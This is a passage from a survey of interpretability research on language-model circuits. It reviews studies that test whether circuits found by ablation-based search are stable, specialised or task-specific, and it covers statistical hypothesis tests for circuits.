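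A finding of no specialisation is convincing only if the method could have detected specialisation. Bayat Makou and colleagues therefore trained small transformers on a task with two known routes. One cue word required the model to copy an answer from the prompt, and another required it to recall a memorised answer. In six models where direct ablations confirmed that the routes used different components, the circuits for the two routes had an overlap of only 0.21, and edges specific to one route gave no benefit on the other.

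However, the circuits in the main experiment were not fully interchangeable. In Pythia-1.4B, circuits found with rarer words reached 92% accuracy on more common words, while circuits found with more common words reached only 72% on rarer ones. Bayat Makou and colleagues attribute this to the larger size of the rare-word circuits. Circuits also did slightly better on their own band, by 0.02 to 0.03 in the table, and this difference was statistically significant.

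They attribute this advantage to resampling because it vanished under zero ablation. But zero ablation reduced the three largest models to near-zero accuracy, leaving little to compare. Under mean ablation, the advantage in those models was larger, at 0.05 to 0.07, though not statistically significant. Weak specialisation therefore remains possible. The study also did not look for specialisation at particular token positions or among features within a component.

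On subject–verb agreement, the edges found in one condition again transferred well to other conditions. Pythia-410M was the only model whose circuits had a statistically significant advantage on their own band, and that advantage was 0.02.

Bayat Makou and colleagues recommend repeating the search, keeping the edges found in most runs, and testing each circuit on the others' data before concluding that the circuits represent different mechanisms. Edges found in at least three of the five conditions recovered nearly all of the full circuits' accuracy in the four larger models.

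They also recommend ablating individual edges, as Miller and colleagues do, whereas many studies restore every outgoing connection of any component in the circuit. In Pythia-1.4B, this more lenient test raised the accuracy of the edges common to all five conditions by 0.85.

### Whether a circuit is specific to its task

A circuit can be stable and necessary for a task without being specific to it. For example, removing the first MLP block from a language model might ruin its arithmetic along with everything else. In *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?*, Li and Subramani (2026) test for specificity by ablating each task's circuit and measuring the damage to other tasks.

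Li and Subramani studied five models with 2 to 4 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Llama 3.2 and Qwen3 families. The tasks were addition, Boolean logic, indirect object identification (IOI), multiple-choice questions about colours, and two sets of school science questions. For each of 1,000 prompts per task, they selected the 10% of components with the highest scores. A task's circuit consists of the components selected on at least half of its prompts. They built circuits from whole attention heads and MLP blocks, and separately from single MLP neurons.

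Consistency is the average share of a single prompt's circuit that also belongs to the task's circuit. Specificity compares the damage from a task's own circuit with the damage from the others. If $\Delta_A^B$ is the drop in accuracy on task $A$ after ablating the circuit for task $B$, the specificity gap with six tasks is

$$\Delta_A^A - \frac{1}{5}\sum_{B \ne A} \Delta_A^B$$

If ablating the addition circuit lowers accuracy on addition by 60 percentage points, and ablating the other circuits lowers it by 55 on average, the gap is 5 points. The table gives the median consistency and the average gap for circuits found with EAP-IG and with relevance patching (RelP), which replaces the gradient with a relevance score.

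| Circuit built from | Method | Consistency | Specificity gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Heads and MLP blocks | EAP-IG | 88.6% | 0.7 points |
| Heads and MLP blocks | RelP | 78.4% | 5.4 points |
| Neurons | EAP-IG | 3.9% | 29.4 points |
| Neurons | RelP | 4.5% | 26.8 points |

Circuits of heads and MLP blocks were consistent but hardly specific. Neuron circuits were much more specific, but the neurons that recurred across prompts made up only a small part of each prompt's circuit. In a preliminary test, learned features in Gemma-2-2B gave much the same result as neurons.

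Shared MLP blocks explain much of the low specificity. In Llama-3.2-3B, 17 components belonged to all six EAP-IG circuits, and 14 of them were MLP blocks. The other three were attention heads, one of which mostly attended to the start of the text, while the other two attended to relevant words whatever the task. Even ablating components found in only one of two compared circuits generally hurt other tasks as much as their own. Addition was an exception, since ablating its exclusive components removed 95% of the accuracy on addition and 25% on the other tasks.

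The choice of method changed the circuit more than the choice of task did. The circuits of heads and MLP blocks that EAP-IG and RelP found for the same task had an average overlap of 0.23, while the circuits that EAP-IG found for two different tasks had an overlap of 0.56.

The low specificity may come partly from the ablation. Li and Subramani chose components by comparing closely matched prompts, which isolates the information that changes the answer. They then set these components to zero, which also removes everything else the components do. An MLP block could contribute something different to each task and still seem unspecific in this test. They reached the same conclusions with mean ablation, but replacing activations with their average can also erase information that several tasks need. Using activations from the matched prompts instead would more closely test the role for which the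 search selected each component.

Li and Subramani recommend testing consistency and specificity as well as necessity and sufficiency, and they warn against assuming that an intervention on a circuit will affect only one behaviour. They add that shared components need not be a fault of the search, because a model may generalise well by reusing parts.

### Hypothesis tests for circuits

Most criteria for a circuit involve thresholds that researchers choose, such as van Breda and Acar's 10 percentage points for faithfulness. *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs* (Shi and colleagues, 2024) instead proposes formal statistical tests of necessity, sufficiency and minimality. Citing this paper, Bayat Makou and colleagues report that many published circuits fail strict tests of necessity and sufficiency.

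A hypothesis test can compare a circuit with random circuits of the same size to show what could happen by chance. Bayat Makou and colleagues compared each of their 75 discovered circuits with 100 random ones, and the discovered circuit performed better every time. A discovered circuit that was no better than a random one would have about a 1% chance of beating all 100. But this test is easy to pass, because a random set of edges may not even connect the input to the output. Li and Subramani used a stricter control, with the same number of heads and MLP blocks or neurons as the circuit. Ablating their Boolean logic circuits did little more damage than ablating this control, even though the circuits of heads and MLP blocks were highly consistent.

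Méloux and colleagues note that Shi and colleagues' tests apply to one fixed circuit. Such a test can show that the circuit performs better than chance, but finding out whether another sample of prompts would have led to a different circuit requires repeated searches.

Bayat Makou and colleagues' test of subject–verb agreement included such repeats, with one circuit for each of three frequency bands in each of three repetitions. If the band made no difference, the three labels could be swapped freely within each repetition, giving $6^3 = 216$ equally likely arrangements. In Pythia-410M, the real arrangement showed the largest advantage for a circuit's own band. The probability of this happening by chance was 1 in 216, or about 0.5%, which rose to 2.3% after correction for testing five models. Three repetitions could not have given a more significant result, so detecting weaker effects would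 require more searches.
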